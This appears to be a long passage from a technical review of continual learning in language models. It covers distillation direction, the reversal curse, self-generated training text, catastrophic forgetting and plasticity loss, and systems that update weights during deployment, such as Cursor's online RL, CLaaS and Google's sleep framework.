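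The researchers trained the students on their own answers, minimising the divergence from student to teacher. On average across four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.10 per cent of problems with structures new to them. Students of the teacher with more tables answered only 13.12 per cent of simple questions about those tables. Using the divergence from teacher to student instead restored much of the missing factual learning.

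Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) explain why in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*. Under the divergence from student to teacher, the correction to each token is multiplied by the student's probability for it. In the earlier two-token example, the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9. When the student gives it 0.2, the two directions push the student's score for that token up by similar amounts, 0.70 from teacher to student and 0.57 from student to teacher. When the student gives it 0.001, the pushes are 0.90 and 0.009, so the first is about a hundred times stronger.

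A student that practises on its own answers also struggles to learn long facts. Cho and colleagues gave a teacher a list of 64 random codes and trained the student to recall them without the list. Students that practised on the correct codes learned long ones well, but those that practised on their own answers failed once the codes exceeded a few dozen tokens. These students had to learn the first character of a code before they could practise the second. If the code was ABCD and a student started with X, the rest of its answer gave it no practice in what comes after A.

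Their remedy moves towards the teacher's answers and the teacher-to-student divergence only at tokens where the teacher and student disagree strongly. They tested it by training a model on research papers and asking questions about them. The answers scored 0.148 before training and 0.764 with the paper in context. Without the paper in context, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the score to 0.390, and the new method raised it to 0.558. The new method therefore recovered only about two thirds of the benefit of reading the paper.

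SDFT did much better on facts. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a model on nine Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's original training. The model then answered 89 per cent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 per cent after training on the articles themselves. This is consistent with the other two papers, because in practice SDFT used the teacher-to-student direction. The teacher also had the correct answer in context, along with the article. When it had only the article, the student's score fell to 75 per cent.

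### The reversal curse

A model may learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. They made up facts about imaginary people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 versions of each. For facts that put the description first, like this one, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts that put the name first, it was right 50.0 per cent of the time in the trained direction and never in the other.

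This happens because training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but not of A after B. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the context instead, models could easily reverse it. A rule can therefore become less useful when it moves from the context into the weights.

Word order matters for instructions too. The Llama-1 models that followed more than 80 per cent of the instructions had trained on the form "Answer this question with that answer". When the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with that when you see this question"), the models followed fewer than 7 per cent. "Press Shift to type a capital" also puts the action before the condition, but in use the condition comes first, so "To type a capital, press Shift" should be better to train on.

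The curse persists in models that learn a fact in only one order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces it to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations such as "parent" and "child". Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, achieved something similar by also training on each text backwards, while keeping names intact. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one, also reduce the curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) proposes a reason why.

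According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), these remedies work only if training makes the model predict the item that the reversed question will ask for, and the model seems to store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact. A developer who reverses rules automatically could also train false ones into the model, because "If there is a fire, sound the alarm" does not mean that every alarm indicates a fire.

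### Training text that the model writes

A model often needs to see a fact in many forms before it can use that fact reliably. *MixSD* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning on new facts often requires repeated variations of each one. But the 30 versions in the Uriah Hawthorne experiment all kept the same order and did not help the model answer the reversed questions. The variations have to include the ways people will later use the fact.

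The model can write these variations itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced a system called SEAL that learns to write useful ones:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
2. For each set, the system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
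4. The system trains the model to write more text like the set that led to the best answers.

The fourth step rewards the model for how useful its training text is, so the model learns to prepare material for its own training. Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on either one passage or 200 at once, then measured the percentage of questions it could answer without being shown the passage.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
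|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reward training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and statements by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passages alone did almost nothing, although the model could understand them well when it read them. Training on its own restatements of them helped considerably, and after two rounds of reward training, these restatements helped slightly more than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) extends SEAL by having the model write its own instructions for what kind of text to produce, instead of using instructions written by people.

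Learning to write such text takes a lot of computation. Testing each set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to fine-tune and test a copy of the model. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it learns from, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write those as well.

Although SEAL uses reinforcement learning, it would not filter out a false rule. Its reward depends on whether the model's answers agree with the passage, so if the passage is wrong, SEAL rewards the text that best teaches the error.

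## Forgetting old knowledge and failing to revise it

Training a lesson into a model's weights makes it last, but can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A second failure is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's capacity to learn new things. A third is failing to replace a fact that has changed. For example, after training on the news that a company has a new chief executive, a model may still name the old one. An agent that learns continuously has to avoid all three, but some remedies for forgetting make facts harder to replace.

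### Forgetting with two weights

A network with two weights can show how forgetting happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Training changes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The second weight stays at 0 because its input is 0, so changing it would not affect the output.

Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0. With weights of (1, 0), the network outputs 1, which is too high. Both inputs are 1, so backpropagation lowers both weights equally until they add up to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The network now outputs 0 for B, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

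It didn't have to forget, because weights of (1, −1) give the right answer on both tasks. But any two weights that add up to 0 are equally good for B, so training on B alone stops at the nearest such pair. Replay, which means training again on old examples, supplies the missing information:

| Training | Weights | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
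| Then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then A again | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Then A and B once more | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each further round halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, −1).

### Replay, penalties and add-on modules

Replay is the most direct remedy, but it requires keeping the old examples. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists storage and privacy among the problems with replay. A company that adapts another developer's language model may never have had the original training text.

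The amount of replay also affects forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which an old and a new behaviour compete for the same probability. If a tenth of the examples in supervised fine-tuning show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model gives that behaviour a tenth of the probability, and without replay the old behaviour gets none. Real tasks are often easier to keep apart because the prompt indicates which behaviour is appropriate.

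A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training takes more steps. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found this by training models with 6 million weights on English and then, at a low rate, on Spanish. With replay, the models could learn Spanish at a high rate without the forgetting this otherwise causes.

A second remedy penalises changes to the weights that matter for old tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (2017), estimates each weight's importance from how strongly it affects the model's outputs. In the two-weight network, only the first weight affects A. If a penalty holds that weight at 1, training on B moves the second weight to −1, which solves both tasks without using any of A's data.

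For a model with 8 billion weights, the penalty requires storing an importance and an old value for every weight, or 16 billion extra numbers. Estimating the importances also takes extra backward passes. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that this extra memory and computation makes such methods hard to use in large-scale training. Their method, CPO, protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, which takes almost no extra computation. It would also work in the two-weight network, because learning A changed only the first weight.

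A third remedy is to freeze the model and train a small add-on module for each new task. The two-weight network could keep its weights at (1, 0) and add a stored adjustment of (−0.5, −0.5) only for task B. This protects A completely, but a program has to identify the current task. Chen and colleagues point out that the modules also accumulate, slow the model slightly, and make it harder for one task to benefit from another.

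All three remedies preserve old knowledge whether or not it is still true. Suppose the correct answer on A changes from 1 to 0, but the replay store still contains the old example. Training equally on both examples brings the first weight to 0.5, which matches neither answer. A penalty on that weight would also hold it near its old value. Clarion's top level can avoid this problem by deleting one outdated rule without changing the others, but a network's weights are not divided into separate rules that can be deleted this way.

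### Measuring transfer

To measure forgetting over a series of K tasks, researchers test the model on every task after each stage of training. If R(i,k) is its accuracy on task k after training on task i, and R(0,k) is its accuracy before any training, then

backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(K,k) − R(k,k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(k−1,k) − R(0,k)], for k = 2 to K

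Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model trained on it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task before the model has trained on it. For example, a model might have these accuracies:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
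| After task 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| After task 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| After task 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Its backward transfer is [(0.40 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.80)]/2, or −0.20. Its forward transfer is [(0.45 − 0.40) + (0.25 − 0.20)]/2, or 0.05. A model that never learns anything has a backward transfer of 0, so backward transfer is hard to interpret without the accuracies.

### Eight methods on one small model

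*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used this kind of test to compare eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

| Method | What changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt |
| ACE | A playbook |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All weights, using given answers |
| SDFT | All weights, using the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights, using rewards |
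| SDPO | All weights, using pairs of better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A trained block of stored internal activity that precedes the prompt |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, with temporary changes for each input |

For SDPO, the paper cites Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method and discusses the results as an example of distillation. But its account of the procedure and its list of settings both describe a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model generates several answers and training favours the high-scoring ones over the low-scoring ones, with no teacher that reads feedback. If the experiments followed this description, the SDPO results provide little evidence about Hübotter and colleagues' method.

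The first test trained the model on three unrelated tasks in sequence: choosing software tools, financial calculations and biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA gained almost 40 per cent on the financial task, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Neither method changed the model's weights, so the forgetting came from rewriting the prompt, and restoring the old prompt should undo it.

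SDFT was the only method whose three final scores were all at or above the untrained model's. SDPO also finished above the untrained model in finance and biology, and both methods kept tool use at around 55 to 60 per cent. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but did not improve steadily.

The test sets had only 50, 128 and 68 questions. On 50 questions, a score of 55 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points. Answers in the wrong format also scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may be loss of the answer format rather than the knowledge being tested.

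For the second test, the researchers found facts that had changed by comparing copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. Each of the three intervals provided 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The researchers used another 50 facts, which stayed the same throughout, to check whether learning the changes damaged other knowledge.

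An answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with the right one. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.18 for the first interval and 0.24 for the third, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on the changed facts and gained 6.2 points in the second interval, without a matching loss on the unchanged ones. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the untrained model on the changed facts.

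The paper calls this damage to unchanged facts "catastrophic memorizing" and says SDFT's losses occur because it uses its own earlier beliefs as a guide. But a second version of the test, in the appendix, undermines that explanation. It removed edits that did not reflect a real change in the world and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. The scores of SDFT and SDPO on the unchanged facts then stayed close to the untrained model's, so poor data or coarse scoring probably caused much of the original damage.

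For example, one of the original test facts required the model to answer "Buenos Aires" when asked for the city twinned with São Paulo. But a city can have many twins, and an edit to the list doesn't make the others wrong.

In the cleaned test, supervised fine-tuning and SDFT did not learn the changed facts either. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The finding that training fails to replace old facts therefore held up better than the finding that it damages unchanged ones. But the paper counts the 500 training facts and 50 test facts separately. If they are different facts, a model could learn every training fact and still fail the test, because knowing one person's new job doesn't help it predict another's. GEPA had an advantage here because its optimiser received scores on the test facts.

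In the third test, the model had to predict whether a company's shares would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The researchers trained it on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The signal in this task is very weak, and the untrained model was right about half the time.

SDFT stayed at about 50 per cent on past years but rose to about 62 per cent on future ones. Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent, supervised fine-tuning was near chance, and GRPO and GEPA got worse on future years. GRPO's reward can reinforce a bad argument when the share price rises for reasons unrelated to the report.

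The SDFT result is weaker than it looks. The last future year, 2020, had only 50 test reports, so 62 per cent would be 31 correct answers. Random guessing would score at least that high about 6 per cent of the time, and a model could also reach that score by predicting "up" more often in a year when most shares rose. The model also did no better than chance on the years it had trained on, which would be odd if it had learned something useful about future years.

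In the last test, an agent carried out linked web tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. The researchers tried only two methods, an ACE playbook and supervised fine-tuning. The playbook raised the success of Qwen3-32B on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Qwen3-8B failed every chain of three or more steps before fine-tuning. Afterwards it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains, 20 per cent of five-step chains and 6.7 per cent (2 out of 30) of ten-step chains.

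Neither result is strong evidence of learning from experience in a way that carries over to new cases. The playbook had no separate test set, so it could contain notes on the same chains it was tested on. The fine-tuned model learned from larger models' successful attempts rather than its own.

The paper warns against reading its results as a ranking. It used one small model without extended reasoning, and most stages updated the weights only about 16 times. Model size could change the order, as it did for SDFT and supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions.

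### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lost some of them as it improved on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several families and sizes of model.

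To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It had to name a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose the image is a 4, and the network begins with the probabilities in the first column:

| Answer | Before training | After rewards for any even digit | After copying a teacher who always answers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
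| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| An odd digit | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Both trained networks always answer correctly, but the one that learned from rewards has changed much less. It samples its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones, so these keep their original proportions. The teacher's answers are also correct, but they train the other network to favour answers it didn't favour before. Shenfeld and colleagues use the name "RL's Razor" for the principle that, of all the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

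In the digit experiment, the divergence from the original network to the trained one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. (The table gives the divergence in the opposite direction, which accounted for 93 per cent.) For the language models, the figure was 71 per cent. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

The strongest support for the explanation comes from an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than learning from rewards, the reverse of the usual result. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the digit network least and trained it on those. They also showed that the benefit of learning from rewards did not depend on punishing wrong answers. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained about as much as GRPO, while a method that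 used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simple linear model. A teacher may prefer "four" to "4", although both are correct. Training the model to copy such a preference can move the boundary between right and wrong answers and cause errors on an earlier task, while training it on rewards leaves the boundary in place. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference of its own, which is not true of any real language model.

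### Reinforcement learning can still forget

Luo and colleagues object that earlier studies used easy tests. Some of the datasets were two to seven years older than the models, which may have seen similar material in their original training. Luo's team therefore trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical images and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for a model with 4 billion weights, and the backward transfer calculated from it. GSPO is a form of reinforcement learning related to GRPO.

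| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

Despite the paper's title, these figures support half of the earlier finding. Reinforcement learning caused a lot of forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning caused more. CPO's penalty prevented most of the forgetting. A penalty on the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, so forgetting depends on which weights change, even if the total change predicts it poorly.

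Luo and colleagues also dispute measuring drift on the new task. In the two-weight network, for example, weights of (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) give the same answer on B, so no measurement on B can distinguish them, yet only the first pair forgets A. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task because a language model has too many old abilities to measure them all. The method in *CFA* (2026) is meant to avoid both problems. It penalises changes in the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs with no real content, so it needs no old data.

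A model trained with reinforcement learning can forget how to answer questions it previously got right, even when the set of questions is fixed. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward, so the questions that affect the weights change as the model improves. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, used successful answers from such runs for supervised fine-tuning. In all six settings, models forgot more when they saw the answers in their original order than when they saw them shuffled.

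The researchers then replayed past successes during reinforcement learning. By the end of ordinary training on mathematics, a model with 8 billion weights had fallen 17.5 points below its best performance on individual questions. With replay it fell only 4.5 points, and its final accuracy was 41.3 per cent instead of 34.4. The gain was larger on puzzles in which letters stand for digits, where replay raised accuracy from 31.8 to 58.6 per cent. Without replay, the model had stopped finding correct answers to some puzzles, so training had no successes on them to reinforce.

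A model that practises on its own answers can still forget earlier skills if the training signal changes it too much. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO retained slightly more than GRPO after training on programming, averaging 42.4 against 41.8 on other tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested the self-distillation version of SDPO on a longer sequence of mathematics, science, tool use and programming. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4 per cent in mathematics against GRPO's 44.7. By the end, it had fallen to 34.4 per cent in mathematics and 9.9 per cent in tool use, while GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

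Wang and colleagues blame SDPO's correction of every token, which also reinforces the teacher's mistakes and stylistic habits. When the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at each step, the errors fed back into the teacher and the model collapsed after the third task. Testing retention after only one new task can therefore miss damage that builds up over several.

Shenfeld, Luo, Shen and their colleagues did not train any model with more than 8 billion weights, and *RL's Razor* lists frontier models as an open question. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in small models, but the size of the advantage may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

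### Loss of plasticity

A model could retain everything and still become unable to learn more. Researchers noticed this in neural networks more than twenty years ago, but the best-known demonstration is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues. They found that networks trained for a long time on changing data gradually lost the ability to learn, and that small networks lost it sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets units that have become nearly inactive.

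Most of the early evidence came from image tasks and small networks. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested language models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

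At first, practice in other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn, but eventually the trend reversed at every size. The smallest models began to get worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. The changes were small, with the largest model's early improvement amounting to a little over 1.5 per cent. The researchers estimated the start of the decline as

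T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. These are extrapolations well beyond the largest model tested, though they agree with an earlier study in which models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

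Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked inside the networks for other causes. In one model, more than 95 per cent of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but among the models they examined closely, the one with the most severe decline showed no such trend. Growing weights and poorly functioning attention (the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words) did not match the decline consistently either.

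A single agent's experience in use would add little to these totals. At 10 million tokens a day, it would take almost 500 years to reach 1.8 trillion. But the formula includes all tokens since the start of training, so a model already trained on trillions of tokens could be near the decline, or past it, on its first day of use.

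## Learning while in use: speed, feedback and testing

A language model could keep all its old knowledge, replace every outdated fact, and still learn too slowly to be useful. One measure of learning speed is the delay between an experience and the first decision it can change. Clarion updates its network after every action, so its delay is one action. Learning is continuous if experience keeps changing the agent's decisions for as long as the agent is in use. It is real-time if those changes come soon enough to help with the situation that prompted them, or with the next one like it.

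A language model's experience can change its later behaviour within a conversation, within hours, or at the next release. Context already works within a conversation, and a playbook works from one task to the next, so the remaining question is how soon the weights need to change. That depends on the task. An agent that updated its weights every night would learn about a new tax law soon enough, but it would not learn in time that someone had moved the knives that morning.

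### At the next release

Most people use models that learn only when the developer releases a new version. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as "largely static".

The wait for a new version can be months or days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, about one every ten weeks. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026, an average of 12 days apart, though these were partly separate products with different trade-offs between speed and depth. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited the pace largely to AI systems that help researchers design, tune and debug the next model. Such help can shorten the time between releases even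 if the new model learns nothing from how people used the old one.

Other developers also treat learning in use as unfinished work. Microsoft writes that today's agents often treat each interaction "as if it's the first", and proposes training them to reflect on a failure, try again and absorb the lesson. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a record of a May investor meeting, attributed to Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which continual learning is central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the record.

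### Within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains two of its models on how people respond to them. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on some of the model's 400 million daily requests.

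The method needs a reward that discourages bad suggestions without discouraging all of them. In the simplified version that they give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance is worth −0.15. Training makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, so the model learns to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

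Q-learning works however the actions were chosen. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its basic form requires actions chosen by the current model, and once the weights change, the old responses came from a different model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to collect data for the next step, and one cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours.

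The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative and refer to similar numbers of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). A programmer who used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79. Nearly all of the gain would then have come from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected.

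Cursor's second model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens of people's interactions with the current version, and convert their responses into rewards.
2. Calculate how to change the weights, and change them.
3. Run the new version on a set of tests to look for significant losses.
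4. Release it if the results are good, and start again.

They measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often, and people sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster.

These gains are modest, and neither experiment isolates the benefit of faster updates. To measure that benefit, Cursor would have to compare a model updated every five hours with one trained on the same number of responses but updated once a month. The comparison would be imperfect, since the monthly updates would rely on older responses, but it would show whether programmers benefit from the shorter wait.

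### From one attempt to the next

An agent in use usually gets only one attempt at a task. It cannot, for example, send eight versions of an email and keep the one that gets the best reply. GRPO trains a model using only the differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so the model cannot learn from a single attempt.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), a system that learns from single attempts. An agent connects to it as it would to any other language model. While the model works, the system stores each attempt with its reward. Once it has enough attempts, a separate trainer running in parallel draws random batches from the store, updates the model and loads the new weights into the running service.

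The trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and updates only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. If one part of a network is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, its adapter could be two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the network adds to the original table. The two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, 0.8 per cent as many as the original, and are quick to update and reload.

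Experience is scarce, so the trainer uses each attempt repeatedly. But the model keeps changing, so old attempts gradually become a poor guide to what it would do now. To limit this problem, the trainer compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. If the limit is 20 per cent, a successful attempt stops raising a token's probability once it is 20 per cent above its original value. The trainer also deletes attempts after a fixed number of updates. With one of the training methods, results improved as this number rose to 25, but training became unstable above that.

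Fallah and colleagues tested the system with 100 scenarios in which Qwen3-8B (the defender) had to follow a developer's rules while another model (the attacker) played the user and tried to make it break them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The scenarios came in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of the defender after each group. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defender followed the rules.

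| Method | Later scenarios it had not yet met | All scenarios, at the end | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Examples from earlier scenarios in the context | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, which uses only the reward | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO, which also learns to estimate future reward | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO, which uses feedback in words | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

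The final scores include scenarios that the model had trained on, so the first column is the better measure of general learning. Even in that column, SDPO's success rate was more than double that of the version that read examples. This is close to the comparison between stored text and changed weights that Continual Learning Bench allows but has not yet reported. Changing the weights worked better here, at least for a small model that may make poor use of a long context. The task also suited training because an automatic checker gave a clear result for every scenario, and few agents get such feedback at work.

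### While the model is reading

Test-time training changes a model's weights by training it on the input before it answers. As in the model's original training, the text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to provide a reward.

A network with one weight can show the process. It predicts each number in a sequence by multiplying the previous number by w. Earlier training has left w at 1, so the network expects numbers to repeat, but the input it now reads is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight changes after each new number:

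| Number read | Prediction | Error | New value of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.875 |

After four predictions the network has nearly learned that the sign always changes. Some systems learn quickly in this way but discard what they learned when the input ends, as In-place TTT did in the comparison of eight methods on Qwen3. The error also measures only how well the model predicts the text. A submarine that learned from its own log in this way would get better at predicting what it usually does, including the turns that took it into mines.

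Researchers at Google have tried to make fast changes persist. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but cannot form new lasting memories. The researchers use an architecture called Hope, which adds blocks of weights that update at different speeds. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, after 3,500 tokens the first has changed three times and the second has not changed at all.

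Each update to a fast block can erase something useful. Before it happens, the model goes through what they call a sleep phase, in which it takes no new input:

1. Calculate the fast block's new weights, but do not apply them yet.
2. Add a small adapter to the slower block.
3. Treat the current model as the teacher, and the model with the new weights and the adapter as the student. Train only the adapter, until the student's answers match the teacher's.
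4. Apply the fast block's new weights, clear out any adapters it had gained from a still faster block, and start using the new adapter.

This is a form of self-distillation in which the student has more weights than the teacher. The model practises on text it generates. It also earns rewards for continuing the teacher's text as the teacher did, because Behrouz and colleagues found that a student could hold the knowledge without using it well. The old weights stay frozen, so this training cannot overwrite them, but the slower block needs room for more adapters. In the example above, it would gain ten between its own updates. One practical option is to reserve the extra weights in advance and switch them on as needed, which limits how many sleeps the model can store.

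A second phase, "dreaming", extends SEAL, the system that learns to write useful training text for itself. While the model writes, it also activates a random set of its weights, so that it may combine ideas that are normally separate. The table shows the method's results on SEAL's own test, as the percentage of questions a model answered about passages it could no longer see.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
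|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with blocks at four speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the improvement disappears without dreaming, so these results are stronger evidence for self-written training text than for the transfer between blocks. Another experiment tests the transfer better. A model read material in Manchu and then in Kalamang, two languages missing from its original training, and translated from both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context did much worse when it learned the two languages in turn than when it learned each separately. Hope, with three stages of transfer, did only slightly worse.

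Behrouz and colleagues also compared several methods on visual puzzles that require finding a pattern from a few examples. A small model solved none with the examples in its context, 10 per cent with test-time training, 72.5 per cent with SEAL and 80 per cent with sleep. The test excluded puzzles that are unsolvable in standard setups. It used only eight puzzles, so the gap between SEAL and sleep is less than one puzzle.

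### How the systems compare with Clarion

| System | When new weights take effect | What it learns from | Who gets the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarion | Before the next action | Rewards for its own actions | One agent |
| Test-time training | While reading | The input text | Often one conversation |
| Sleep | After a set number of tokens | What it has read, and text it generates | Users of that copy |
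| CLaaS | After a batch of attempts | Rewards for its own attempts | Users of that adapter |
| Cursor Tab | After 1.5 to 2 hours | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Everyone who uses the model |
| Composer | After about 5 hours | People's responses to its work | Everyone who uses the model |
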